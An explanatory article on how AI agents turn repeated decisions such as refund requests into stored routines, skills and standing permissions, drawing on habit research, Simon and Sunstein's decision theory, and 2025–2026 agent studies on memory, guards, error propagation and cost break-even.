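# Delegating repeated decisions to AI agents: routine, monitoring and reversal

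## What it means to hand a repeated decision to routine

Delegating a repeated decision to an AI agent means letting it settle the same kind of question many times, usually with less thought each time. Typical examples are refund requests, expense claims and support tickets. Over time, the agent may apply a stored procedure instead of working out each case, and the people supervising it may approve a whole class of cases at once rather than review each one.

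In a hypothetical shop, an AI agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day. At first it uses case-by-case reasoning, which means that for each request it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, consults the returns policy and works out what to do. After a few weeks, the staff notice that 800 of the daily requests look alike (unopened goods, returned within 30 days, worth less than 50 dollars). They save a procedure that checks those three conditions and pays the refund if all are met. This procedure is a routine, because the agent applies it to a recurring kind of decision without reasoning through each case again. The agent still reasons through the other 200 requests, which involve problems such as broken items and missing receipts.

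The second handover concerns the staff. In the first weeks, an employee approves every refund that the agent proposes. Later, the manager approves a whole class of refunds in advance by announcing that those under 50 dollars on unopened goods no longer need individual approval.

Either handover can happen without the other. If only the agent has handed over its part, a script proposes 800 identical refunds and a person still looks at each one, or at least can. If only the manager has, the agent still reasons about every request, but no person sees the result before the money leaves. Once both have, neither a model nor a person considers the individual request, so anything the three conditions miss goes unexamined.

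The guard is the check that sends each request either to the routine or to case-by-case reasoning. Coverage is the share of requests that the guard sends to the routine, here 80%. The fallback path is whatever decides the rest, either the slower reasoning agent or a person. If the guard sends an ordinary request to the fallback path, the shop uses some unnecessary reasoning. A false admission, in which the guard sends an unusual request to the routine and the routine answers wrongly, is more serious because no later step lets anyone notice the mismatch.

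### Where a routine is stored

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a request and a list of tools, which are functions such as "look up order" or "issue refund". The model writes a call, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. Nothing in the loop requires the model to retain what it worked out last time. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for agents, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and approaches the hundred-and-first as if it were new.

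A routine therefore has to be stored somewhere, and the least deliberate place is the conversation history. Each call to the model includes earlier tool calls and their results, so the forty-first refund request reaches the model with a record of forty refunds handled the same way. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes how this record lets an agent settle on a preferred set of tools, which it can keep preferring after they stop being reliable. Memory notes last longer. The agent saves these short texts and the program loads them into later sessions, such as "for this supplier's kettles, refund without asking for photos."

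A skill is more formal: it is a reusable procedure saved for an agent as instructions, a script or both. Jiang and colleagues define it by four components: a condition for when the skill applies, a policy that maps what the agent observes to actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent or another program can call it. In the shop, the guard with its three tests determines when the skill applies, the sequence of look-ups and the payment is the policy, the payment system's confirmation is the stopping condition, and the interface is a name such as "standard refund" with an order number as input. These components distinguish a skill from a tool, which is a single call with no decision-making inside it, and from a plan, which the agent draws up once and then discards.

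A script is ordinary program code that runs without model inference, and it can form part of a skill or stand alone. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, rank the versions of a skill by how much of the work the model still does, from a bundle of instructions that it reasons through to a fully deterministic script. So "routine" is partly a matter of degree. A model that reads the refund instructions may still stop when a customer mentions that the parcel contained someone else's medication, but a script that checks only date, price and packaging will not stop.

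The last place is the standing permission, a setting that lets the surrounding program carry out a class of actions without asking anyone first. It stores the human half of the double handover, while the other four places store the agent's half. Anyone judging a delegation has to inspect all five, because deleting a bad script does not remove a recommendation of the same shortcut from a memory note, or revoke the permission that lets the agent act on it.

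### Habit, and what the comparison is good for

People who build such systems often call the process habit formation. Weber and Taneja, who work at a company and propose the method, borrow the structure of habit but do not claim that the underlying processes are alike. That structure is useful because psychologists use "habit" to mean something narrower than a frequent action.

In the psychology of learning, a habit is a response that a cue triggers and that does not depend on the current value of its outcome. A goal-directed action is one that an animal performs because it expects a result it currently wants. The two look the same. A rat that presses a lever to release food may do so because it wants the food, or only because it is in the box with the lever. Anthony Dickinson's work in the 1980s, including his 1985 paper on actions and habits, established one experimental test as the criterion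 for distinguishing them.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the test, called outcome devaluation. First, a rat learns to press a lever for a food pellet. Then, separately from the lever pressing, the experimenter pairs the pellet with an injection that makes the rat ill, so that it comes to dislike the food. A control group gets the same pellets and injection on different days and develops no such dislike. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so they cannot learn that pressing now produces something unpleasant and must rely on what they already know. If a rat that dislikes the pellets presses less than the control group, its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses as before, its pressing was a habit, even though it would refuse the pellet if offered it.

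Repetition alone does not determine whether a rat's behaviour becomes habitual or stays goal-directed. In one experiment Bouton reviews, rats could earn food only while a tone sounded, and only about half the tones brought any. The rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other training methods can produce a habit after about 360. When every tone brought at least one reward, habit appeared. Bouton's explanation is that attention to a behaviour fades once its result is fully predictable. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, trained rats to earn food that depended on how many times they pressed, and found that goal-directed control seemed, if anything, to grow with practice. The evidence that repetition produces habits is weaker still in people. *Shifting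 the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, and no sign that extensive training made people insensitive to devaluation.

This limits what carries over to software. A rat needs particular conditions and long practice before it stops responding to the value of the outcome, whereas a refund script is insensitive to it from the first run because nothing in the script represents why the shop pays refunds. The test itself still applies. Suppose the kettle supplier starts sending automatic replacements for a faulty batch, so that a refund now compensates the customer twice. The requests look exactly as they did last week, but the reason for paying them is gone, and the test is whether the routine still pays. Weber and Taneja propose testing this deliberately, by removing in simulation the objective that a routine serves and checking whether the routine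 stops.

A second finding from psychology is the Einstellung effect, in which established routines prevent people from finding other, possibly more efficient solutions (Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić, 2020, *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*). This can happen even when the routine still serves its purpose. Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942 and named the effect after a German word for a mental set.

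Luchins used puzzles in which a person must measure out an amount of water with three jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* gives a set of them. In one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the task is to obtain 100. The solver fills B, pours off enough to fill A, and then fills C twice from what remains. This leaves 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 quarts, or B − A − 2C. The same formula solves several more problems, and by then the solver has a routine. The next problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The formula still works, because 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but the solver could also fill A and pour off C, because 23 − 3 = 20. The problem after that has jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The short method still works, because 28 − 3 = 25, but the routine leaves 76 − 28 − 6 = 42 quarts instead of 25.

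People who had practised the long formula tended to keep using it where the short one would do. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of them found a shorter solution after Luchins told them "Don't be blind". Crooks and McNeil (2009) report in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that more practice makes performance worse. On problems where the formula doesn't work, people who have learned it take longer to find the answer or never find it, according to the summary of this research in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*.

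The last jar problem also shows a difference between a person and a script. Someone who gets 42 can see that the stated target is 25, and starts looking for another method, however slowly. A refund request comes with no stated target, so a script that gets the wrong result moves on to the next customer unless someone has built in a separate check.

### Deciding in advance how to decide

Routine can still be reasonable. Organisations relied on it long before they had agents to delegate to, and theorists of decision-making explained why. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to treat it as new. It is non-programmed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. Simon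 described these as two ends of a continuum, and the shop's 1,000 requests fall at different points along it.

In *Second-Order Decisions* (1998), a working paper that appeared in the journal *Ethics* the following year, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit ask how people should choose among the alternatives to deciding case by case. They use the title phrase for strategies that people adopt before a choice arises, to avoid it or make it easier. These strategies include rules, routines, small reversible steps and delegation to someone else. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort them by when the thinking happens. The refund examples in the table are not from the paper.

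| Strategy | Thinking in advance | Thinking at each decision | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and routines | Much | Little | Staff work out the three conditions once, and a script applies them |
| Delegation | Little | Possibly much, by the delegate | The agent reasons through each request |
| Small steps | Little | Little | The agent may pay up to 10 dollars this week, and the manager looks again on Friday |

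Delegating a decision to an agent is different from handing it to a routine. When a manager stops approving individual refunds and delegates them to an agent, the burden of thinking passes to the agent. If the agent then adopts a routine, the burden does not stay with the agent either. Sunstein (2023) notes in *Second-Order Decisions*, a book chapter that revises the earlier paper, that any delegate may itself resort to rules, small steps or further delegation. This is familiar and fairly visible when the delegate is human, but a manager who delegates refunds to an AI agent may believe that it considers each case when she has in effect adopted a rule she never read.

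To explain when such a strategy is worthwhile, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit offer what they call a somewhat crude generalisation: rational people try to minimise the sum of the costs of making decisions and the costs of error. If optimal decisions had no costs, judging each case individually would be best, but they do. In the three set-ups that measured reasoning separately, Weber and Taneja found that planning made up 95.3% to 97.2% of the text their reasoning agents generated on a workload of database questions whose plan never changed.

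Some made-up prices show how the sum behaves. Say that reasoning through a refund costs the shop 10 cents and running the routine costs 1 cent. On 800 requests the routine saves 72 dollars a day. If a wrong refund costs 40 dollars, two additional errors a day wipe out the saving, which is an additional error rate of a quarter of one per cent. Now take the other handover. An employee who spends a minute on each of those 800 requests at 30 dollars an hour costs 400 dollars a day, so withdrawing her breaks even at ten additional errors. The human handover saves far more money and can absorb more mistakes before it stops paying, which may be why it tempts managers even when the agent's own routine would barely be worth the trouble. (Both figures leave out the cost of writing and maintaining the routine.)

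Sunstein warns against taking the word "sum" too literally, since the costs differ in kind and no simple metric can compare them. A refund paid to a cheat and a refund refused to an honest customer may both cost 40 dollars, but few shops would regard them as the same mistake. Settling answers in advance also lets people plan, a benefit the sum leaves out, and this can favour a rule even where individual decisions would be correct and costless. Evidence on agents gives this argument some support. When Weber and Taneja ran 42 tasks three times each, the answers differed between runs on 38% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model. Customers who make identical requests and get different answers have reason to object, however accurate the agent is on average.

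However, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit accept the standard complaint that a rule applies in some cases where its reasons do not, and fails to apply in others where they do. One remedy is to soften the rule, and they distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption. "Pay, except where the account is under fraud review" is a rule with an exception, while "Pay, unless and until a fraud review turns up" is a presumption. Both give the same result when the agent can see whether a review exists. When the fraud system is down, an agent following the presumption pays. An agent following the rule is not authorized to pay or to refuse, so the request must wait or go to the fallback path. A manager who writes only "pay unless under review" leaves whoever codes the guard to choose between the two.

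## How an agent turns repeated reasoning into a routine

An agent can acquire a routine without anyone deciding that it should. If the surrounding program saves finished cases and shows the model the most similar ones with each new request, the model tends to repeat its earlier decisions. Staff can also build a routine deliberately by reviewing past runs, writing a script for the common case and adding a guard to it. A manager can read a script before it handles its first request, but she will usually learn that the model is copying past cases only from a string of similar decisions.

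### Copying earlier answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues call this tendency experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). When a new task closely resembles one in memory, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output too. They studied three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the program retrieved one to four similar cases and gave them to the model as worked examples.

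The researchers then varied which finished cases the program added to memory. One version added none and kept its initial 100 or 180 records. A second added every case, a third added only those a language model judged good, and a fourth added only those that passed a comparison with the known correct answer (a stand-in for a careful human reviewer). The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

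| Cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that saved every case did worse than agents that saved nothing, clearly so for health records and driving, even though the health-records agent ended with 2,411 examples to draw on instead of 100. Saving only correct cases more than doubled that agent's success rate. Copying past cases can therefore make an agent better or worse, depending on who checks the answers before they are saved. A language model is a risky checker, since it helped a good deal with health records but left the driving agent worse off than saving nothing would have.

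Mistakes accumulate because each copied mistake becomes a new example. Suppose the refund agent pays for a kettle that a third-party seller should have refunded. The program saves the case and gives it to the agent as a worked example when the next such request arrives. Within a month, the memory contains thirty such refunds, which look like settled practice. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To measure it, they reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's paths with correct ones. The gap between the two versions kept widening when the program saved everything or relied on the model's judgement.

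Deletion also depends on a good judge. When the program also removed records that had repeatedly led to poor answers, accuracy on health records rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. With the language model as judge, the same rule cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. These effects may differ in size in current models, although the researchers also found experience-following in the larger GPT-4o and in DeepSeek-V3.

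### Building a routine on purpose

Language-model agents have only recently begun to build routines deliberately. The survey by Jiang and colleagues describes how Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft, used a curriculum mechanism to propose harder and harder tasks and treated each success on a new task as a candidate skill. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted reusable workflows from an agent's past runs and supplied them to the agent in later runs.

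Weber and Taneja object that such systems either overwrite a procedure when they improve it or let the library grow without keeping rival versions of the same procedure. Their design starts from the log of past runs. At each point where the agent had to choose a next step, a program measures how predictable the choice was, given the information the agent had. It uses conditional entropy, which is zero when the same situation always led to the same step. If the refund agent received 800 requests for cheap, unopened, recent goods and refunded 797 of them, the entropy of that choice is about 0.04 bits, whereas an even split between refunding and refusing would give 1 bit. A choice that predictable can become a fixed line in a script. If the choices vary but follow a learnable pattern, the program tries to distil the pattern. It leaves all other choices out of the routine.

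The design also allows replaying old runs with small changes, to find where the routine should stop applying, and running short simulations that branch off from a real case. Weber and Taneja trust the simulations less than plain replay because errors compound the longer a simulation runs.

The next step is to write the script. In the paper's main experiment, an agent wrote it from two solved examples of each kind of question, and the program then tested it on a third example the agent had not seen. More evidence does not make this step easier. In a related test, the success rate for finding a usable procedure fell from 100% with one recorded run to 90% with fifty. The procedure only had to reproduce the runs it came from, and a single run has no others to conflict with. Reproducing one past refund is therefore very weak evidence that a refund script works.

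Each script has its own guard. A new request goes first to the version that relies least on the model. If the request does not match that version's guard, it passes to the next version. A request that matches none of the guards goes to the fallback path, the original reasoning agent, which accepts everything. The shop might need only two layers, the refund script and that agent.

A new script never overwrites earlier versions. It has to pass tests before it takes any requests, and every version it builds on must still run. A routine can therefore be withdrawn by sending its requests to an older version, without rebuilding anything. The staff have good reason to expect the original reasoning agent to cope with these requests, because it has still been deciding 200 a day. They have less reason to expect this as more scripts are added, because the intermediate scripts handle most of what the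 newest one declines and the original agent gets only the strangest cases.

A guard can also learn from corrections, but these record only the current guard's mistakes, which can skew what it learns. In a second experiment by Weber and Taneja, the guard had to decide whether to look up documents before answering a question or to answer directly. A guard that answered everything directly produced 69 corrections, and in every one the right choice was to look something up. A guard with only those corrections in memory would always choose to look things up. Recording the decisions that needed no correction as well restored the balance. The refund shop would have the same problem if reviewers corrected only wrong payments, because the agent's memory would then contain only refusals.

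Corrections did help guards that already chose both ways. Their accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points after 100 runs, and it rose as much on kinds of questions those runs didn't include. Another 100 runs brought no measurable gain.

### Identical answers and correct answers

The disagreement between runs mentioned earlier comes from the main experiment, where models turned plain-English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Weber and Taneja wrote 42 questions, three of each of 14 kinds, and gave them all to four reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 5 produced three identical queries for 26 of the questions, GLM-4.6 for 13, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking for 11 each.

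These counts compare the queries character by character, which makes the models look less consistent than they were, because two differently worded queries can return the same rows. Weber and Taneja also ran the queries against the database, and every model got all three attempts right on at least 32 of the 42 questions (76%). The two models with only 11 identical answers therefore had at least 21 questions on which the wording changed but the result was right every time. This variation gives a customer waiting for a refund no reason to object, though an auditor who wants to see one procedure applied throughout still may.

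The routine was tested on a different set of 76 questions, each under six configurations, for a total of 456 inputs. For every input, it chose the same procedure and the same parameters in all five repeats. A parameter is a value that the procedure needs from the request, such as a customer's name or a date. A script involves no random sampling, so the same parameters must produce the same query.

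The routine was also wrong on 51 of the 456. The largest fault involved month-end dates. Some procedures asked for orders dated *before* a given day, so a question about April needed 1 May as its parameter. The model that filled in the parameters supplied the last day of the month instead, and the query dropped every order placed on that day. It made this mistake at all 51 places where a procedure needed such a date. Because the mistake was consistent, there was no disagreement between runs to alert anyone, as there might have been with a reasoning agent that errs at random. Such an agent might also have got some of these right.

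Repeatability is useful when something goes wrong. If a refund script applies the wrong deadline, staff can reproduce the error, work out which past requests it affected and correct them all with one change. Weber and Taneja expect this to help auditors, but they acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that auditors work faster or more accurately with a routine than with a reasoned run.

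### What the guard lets through

On the original 42 questions, the routine was no worse than any of the four models, within a margin of five percentage points. This was an easy test because the questions differed only in names and numbers from the examples the scripts were based on. Weber and Taneja therefore tested 40 reworded questions. Their guard at that stage matched exact phrases, such as "How many orders has … placed?", and it covered none of the 40. Every question went to the fallback path, which is the safe way to fail, but a shop whose guard matches "unopened" and misses "still sealed" has built a routine that hardly ever runs.

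A call to a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the phrase-matching. The model received a short description of each procedure and had to pick one or decline. With the scripts unchanged, coverage rose from 0 to 39 of the 40 reworded questions.

One of the 39 answers was wrong, a false-admission rate of 2.6%. The question was how many "product-category support tickets" the company had resolved. The guard picked the right procedure but filled in the category as "product-category" instead of "product". The query ran without an error and returned 0, but the correct answer was 19. With so few questions the true rate is uncertain, and Weber and Taneja give an interval of 0.5% to 13.2%.

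For the refund shop, 2.6% of 800 requests would be about 21 wrong answers a day. At the prices assumed earlier, two additional errors a day would wipe out the saving from the agent's own routine. Not all 21 would necessarily be additional, since reasoning agents also make mistakes, and the most accurate of the four models in this experiment answered 86.5% of the questions correctly. The guard's task is also easier in the shop if it reads the date, price and packaging from an order record rather than interpreting a customer's prose.

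Weber and Taneja wrote 80 harder questions near the edge of what the procedures could handle, to find out where false admissions concentrate. The guard admitted 50 of them, and the routine answered 13 of those (26%) wrongly. Because they made the questions difficult on purpose, this figure does not estimate the error rate for ordinary traffic, but the results do show what kind of mistake to expect. The error rate was 39.1% where a parameter resembled a category name or a keyword, and only 4.2% on questions written to provoke confusion between similar procedures, the mistake they had anticipated. In 9 of the 13 cases the guard had chosen the right procedure and given it the wrong parameter, and in three of those the only error was capitalization.

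Choosing a procedure and filling in its parameters are different jobs, and doing both in a single model call worked less well than separating them. On a set of 456 inputs, the single call always chose the right procedure but sometimes got the parameters wrong. Weber and Taneja left the choice of procedure as it was and moved the parameters to a separate small call, which received only the details of the chosen procedure. Accuracy rose from 0.888 to 0.952, at less than half the cost.

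They also tried filling in the parameters with ordinary code, which looked up each value in the database and declined if it found no match. This scored 0.925 without calling a model again, and sent 16 answers that would have been wrong to the fallback path. They tried to improve the model by restricting it to the 38 real customer names, but this made the results worse. When the right name was not obvious, the model picked another real customer because it could not leave the field blank. A refund routine that must always produce an order number is prone to the same mistake.

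The fallback path is easy to leave out in practice. Weber and Taneja report that the document-lookup guard in their second experiment had no way to decline a question, although their design called for one, and that it never passed a question on in 30,240 scored decisions. Their paper is a company preprint, and they wrote the database questions themselves. For the second experiment, they took questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset, but wrote the rewordings and decided which questions needed a lookup. The finding about parameters is the easiest to trust because it counts against their own design. The rates need measuring again in any new setting.

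### Whether saved skills help

Many agents use skills that contain instructions instead of a fully scripted procedure, and the evidence on these skills comes from more than one group. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without skills on 87 tasks. Three combinations of model and surrounding program solved 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points more of the tasks with skills curated by people than with no skills. When the agents used skills they had written themselves, the same three combinations solved 8.1 to 11.5 points fewer than with no skills.

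A review of the runs found several causes. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills were wrong but written with confidence. The agents wrote them before attempting the task, with no record of past successes to draw on. The result is therefore evidence against asking an agent to write down how refunds work on its first day, but weaker evidence about skills based on a few hundred finished refunds.

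Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested skills that did come from past runs, mostly on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. They gave agents either cleaned-up records of five earlier runs or a short skill distilled from those records. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 59.1% with no help and 55.9% with the records. The skill's advantage over the records is only just statistically distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.8 to 11.4 points. Its advantage over no help is small.

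The average effect was small, but results varied widely with the runs used to write the skill. OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59.4% of one set of tasks unaided, 75.5% with skills distilled from five successful runs, and 51.6% with skills from five failed runs. Both agents did worse with skills distilled only from failures than with no skill, on all three sets of tasks. Results also depended on whether the model that wrote the skill was told which runs had succeeded. In one comparison, which used three successes and two failures, a Gemini agent solved 74.6% of the tasks when the writer was told and 40.0% when it was not, compared with 50.0% unaided. A shop's log of its agent's refunds is therefore less useful for writing skills if it doesn't record whether each refund was right.

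In the same study, the skill acted as what Jiang, Huang and colleagues call a procedural anchor in 65.7% of cases, giving the agent an order of steps, a set of tools or a list of checks. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the working environment, which a checklist can help prevent, fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, while errors in the underlying logic fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills also introduced a new problem, as the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs. On this evidence, a refund skill should reliably get the agent to look up the order before paying, but it will do less to help an agent that has misunderstood the returns policy.

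Skills help less when the agent has to decide which one to use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) ran 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers first told the agent to load the right skills, then left the decision to the agent, and then mixed in irrelevant skills. Performance dropped substantially with each change, even though the right skills were always available.

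Jiang, Huang and colleagues report results that seem to conflict with this. When they enlarged the collection from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success stayed at just under 40%, possibly because even their smallest collection left the choice to the agent, so most of the loss had already occurred. They also point out that a related skill can be of some use. The model doesn't need to make the choice for a decision as regular as a standard refund, because three conditions in a guard can settle it.

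### Lessons from a lucky or unlucky run

An agent that writes its own skills or notes has to judge why a run succeeded or failed, and sometimes the reason is chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether chance outcomes influence the notes. The study used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log of several hundred runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, the agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model received the log, a report of the failure and the lesson, and had to name the tool it would use next.

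The log already contained all the lesson's evidence about the tools. Even so, across 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Some of those choices are defensible, because a failure might mean that the better tool has just broken. In half of the settings, the log included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled this out. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 4 percentage points in those settings and by 18 in the others.

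Lucky successes, by contrast, had almost no effect. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and happened to succeed, the next session picked that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% without it. So these models rarely mistook a lucky success for a good method, at least when they had a clear log. An agent with only its notes would find that mistake harder to avoid, but the experiment did not cover that situation.

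Models also varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool 39.1% of the time after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson Opus wrote began, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Nakayashiki reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5% by adding three sentences to the instruction for writing lessons, which asked the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time. A different instruction, which was the same for successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code before collecting the data, which rules out choosing the analysis to suit the result. But each test involved one lesson, read once, in an artificial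 setting, whereas in the refund shop a note such as "the courier's tracking service failed, use the customer's word instead" might stay in memory for months.

A mistake in a note can also persist after the note is deleted. The agent follows the note, the program records what the agent did, and a model later writes a new note from that record that repeats the mistake. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later notes that fit this account, though they do not claim to have proved it. To prevent it, they keep only the records of past runs. When a new task arrives, a model either uses the relevant records directly or writes guidance from them for that task alone, which the program then discards.

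They tested this with three models on three sets of tasks, making nine comparisons. Their method beat storing the notes, the records or both in eight. Storing records beat storing notes in seven. Agents that stored notes still beat agents with no memory in all nine, so the problem they describe reduces the benefit of notes but doesn't eliminate it.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that distilled skills did better than records, which seems to conflict with this result, but the circumstances differed. Their skills came from a fixed set of five runs, and no skill fed into the next. Wang and colleagues let the memory grow over ten rounds, each building on the last. Distilling experience once, from runs that someone has checked, is safer than letting an agent do it repeatedly from its own output. Discarding the guidance each time also means giving up the routine, because the model works through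 every task again and the manager has no fixed procedure to read.

*Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stored skill but makes it harder for a single run to change it. A model examines a batch of runs in which the agent used the skill. For each run, it suggests changes to when the skill should start, what steps it should contain or when it should end. Another step merges these suggestions, keeping those that recur and dropping those that conflict or that only one run supports. The resulting candidate skill must then pass a check against the recorded runs. For each recorded action, the program divides the probability that the model would take that action under the new skill by the probability under the old one. A ratio above 1 counts in the candidate's favour if the run went better than average from that point, and against it if the run went worse.

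In the refund shop, such a skill would probably not change after one failed call to the tracking service, but it probably would if the service failed in twelve of thirty runs.

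## Which decisions to hand over

An agent can form a routine for almost any decision it meets repeatedly, including some that it should reason through case by case or leave to a person. Before handing over a decision, the shop can ask how often it recurs, how stable its conditions are, whether anyone would notice an error, how much an error would cost, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the law requires a person to decide. Recurrence and stability come first because the shop can largely assess them from its own records. Irreversibility or a legal requirement can rule out a decision however much money a routine would save.

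*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including uncertainty, criticality (how much a failure would matter), verifiability and reversibility. How often the task recurs also matters, though it is not on the list, because setting up a routine takes work that only repeated use can justify.

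### Enough repetition to repay the cost

Weber and Taneja express this as an inequality. A routine pays for itself when

N × R > A + N × M + K

N is the number of requests the routine will handle before the mix of requests changes, and R is the cost of reasoning through one request. A is the one-off cost of creating and admitting the routine, M is the cost of monitoring each use, and K is the cost of keeping the fallback path working. K is small in the refund shop because the reasoning agent still decides 200 requests a day.

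The inequality has no term for running the routine, so in practice R has to mean the difference between reasoning and running the routine. Weber and Taneja measured that difference in their database experiment by counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Creating a routine took 7,691 tokens, and each use took 888, nearly all of them input to the model call that serves as the guard. The reasoning models used between 1,032 and 1,998 tokens per question. Compared with the model that used the fewest, each use of the routine saves 1,032 − 888 = 144 tokens, so the routine breaks even after about 53 uses (7,691 ÷ 144).

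| Reasoning model replaced | Tokens per question | Saved per use | Uses to break even | Net saving after 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,032 | 144 | 53 | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,348 | 460 | 17 | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1,365 | 477 | 16 | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,998 | 1,110 | 7 | 51.7% |

The token saving depends mostly on how much unnecessary reasoning the routine replaces. Sonnet produced a block of reasoning on only 4 of its 126 calls and was still the most accurate of the four models. A shop whose agent already handles standard refunds with little reasoning would therefore save few tokens.

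At 800 requests a day, the refund routine would reach even the highest of these break-even points within a couple of hours. Warranty claims on a discontinued kettle are a poor candidate for delegation. If three arrive each year, a routine would take more than two years to reach 7 uses and almost eighteen to reach 53, and the warranty terms will probably have changed by then.

These counts are optimistic because they leave out monitoring, maintenance and staff time. At the shop's made-up prices, the routine saves 9 cents a request, so it takes about 333 uses to recover one hour of an employee's time at 30 dollars. Weber and Taneja expect the inequality to fail for procedures that belong to one customer and run a few hundred times a year. For those procedures, they would justify a routine by how easy it is to audit.

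A software supplier could spread the cost of a refund routine by offering it to many shops. But a guard built from one shop's requests is fitted to how that shop's customers phrase things, so each new shop may need its own version, and the cost of each version would be spread over fewer requests.

### The smallest class worth a routine

Once an agent has several routines, adding another can make every request more expensive, because the model call that serves as the guard has to read a description of every procedure, even irrelevant ones, before choosing one. Weber and Taneja increased the number of procedures from 5 to 30 while keeping the questions the same, and found that each additional procedure added $0.0000564 to the cost of every request.

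The new procedure adds $0.0000564 of reading to every request but saves the cost of reasoning only on the requests it handles. If it handles a share s of requests and reasoning costs R per request, it saves money only when s × R is greater than $0.0000564. Reasoning cost between $0.0018 and $0.0043 per question in the experiment, so the minimum share was between 1.3% and 3.2%, depending on the model. For the refund shop, that would be 13 to 32 of the 1,000 daily requests. A routine for gift-card refunds that handled five requests a day would add 5.6 cents in daily reading costs and save about 2 cents at most, so it would lose money even if it never made a mistake.

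The amounts are tiny, and the minimum falls as reasoning gets more expensive. At the shop's made-up price of 10 cents per request, one gift-card refund a day would meet it. A guard written in ordinary code, like the shop's three tests, avoids nearly all of this cost, but the cost builds up when the guard is a model. In a later test with 20 procedures, the model guard used 2,360 tokens per request, more than any of the four models had needed to reason through a question.

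Weber and Taneja trace this to the utility problem, which Steven Minton described in a 1990 paper on programs that learn from their own problem-solving. Such a program slows down unless it is selective about what it stores, because checking whether each stored rule applies takes time. Soar and ACT-R, two long-running programs that model human thinking, both performed worse as they accumulated rules, and the remedy in both cases was forgetting. Weber and Taneja's design likewise removes routines that go unused for a set period, but it never removes the original reasoning agent. None of its admission tests yet checks whether a new routine will handle enough requests.

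Very narrow routines also weaken the evidence for the system as a whole. A routine that handles 1% of requests can pass its tests on little evidence. A hundred such routines could together cover everything the shop does, while a single routine covering the same work would have to pass a much harder test.

### Conditions that will last

N counts only the uses before conditions change, so a common decision can still be too unstable for a routine. Suppose a supplier recalls a toaster and sets special refund terms, then revises them after 40 requests. A routine for the original terms would have recovered its cost compared with using three of the four models in the table, but not compared with using Sonnet. It would also have started making mistakes as soon as the terms changed.

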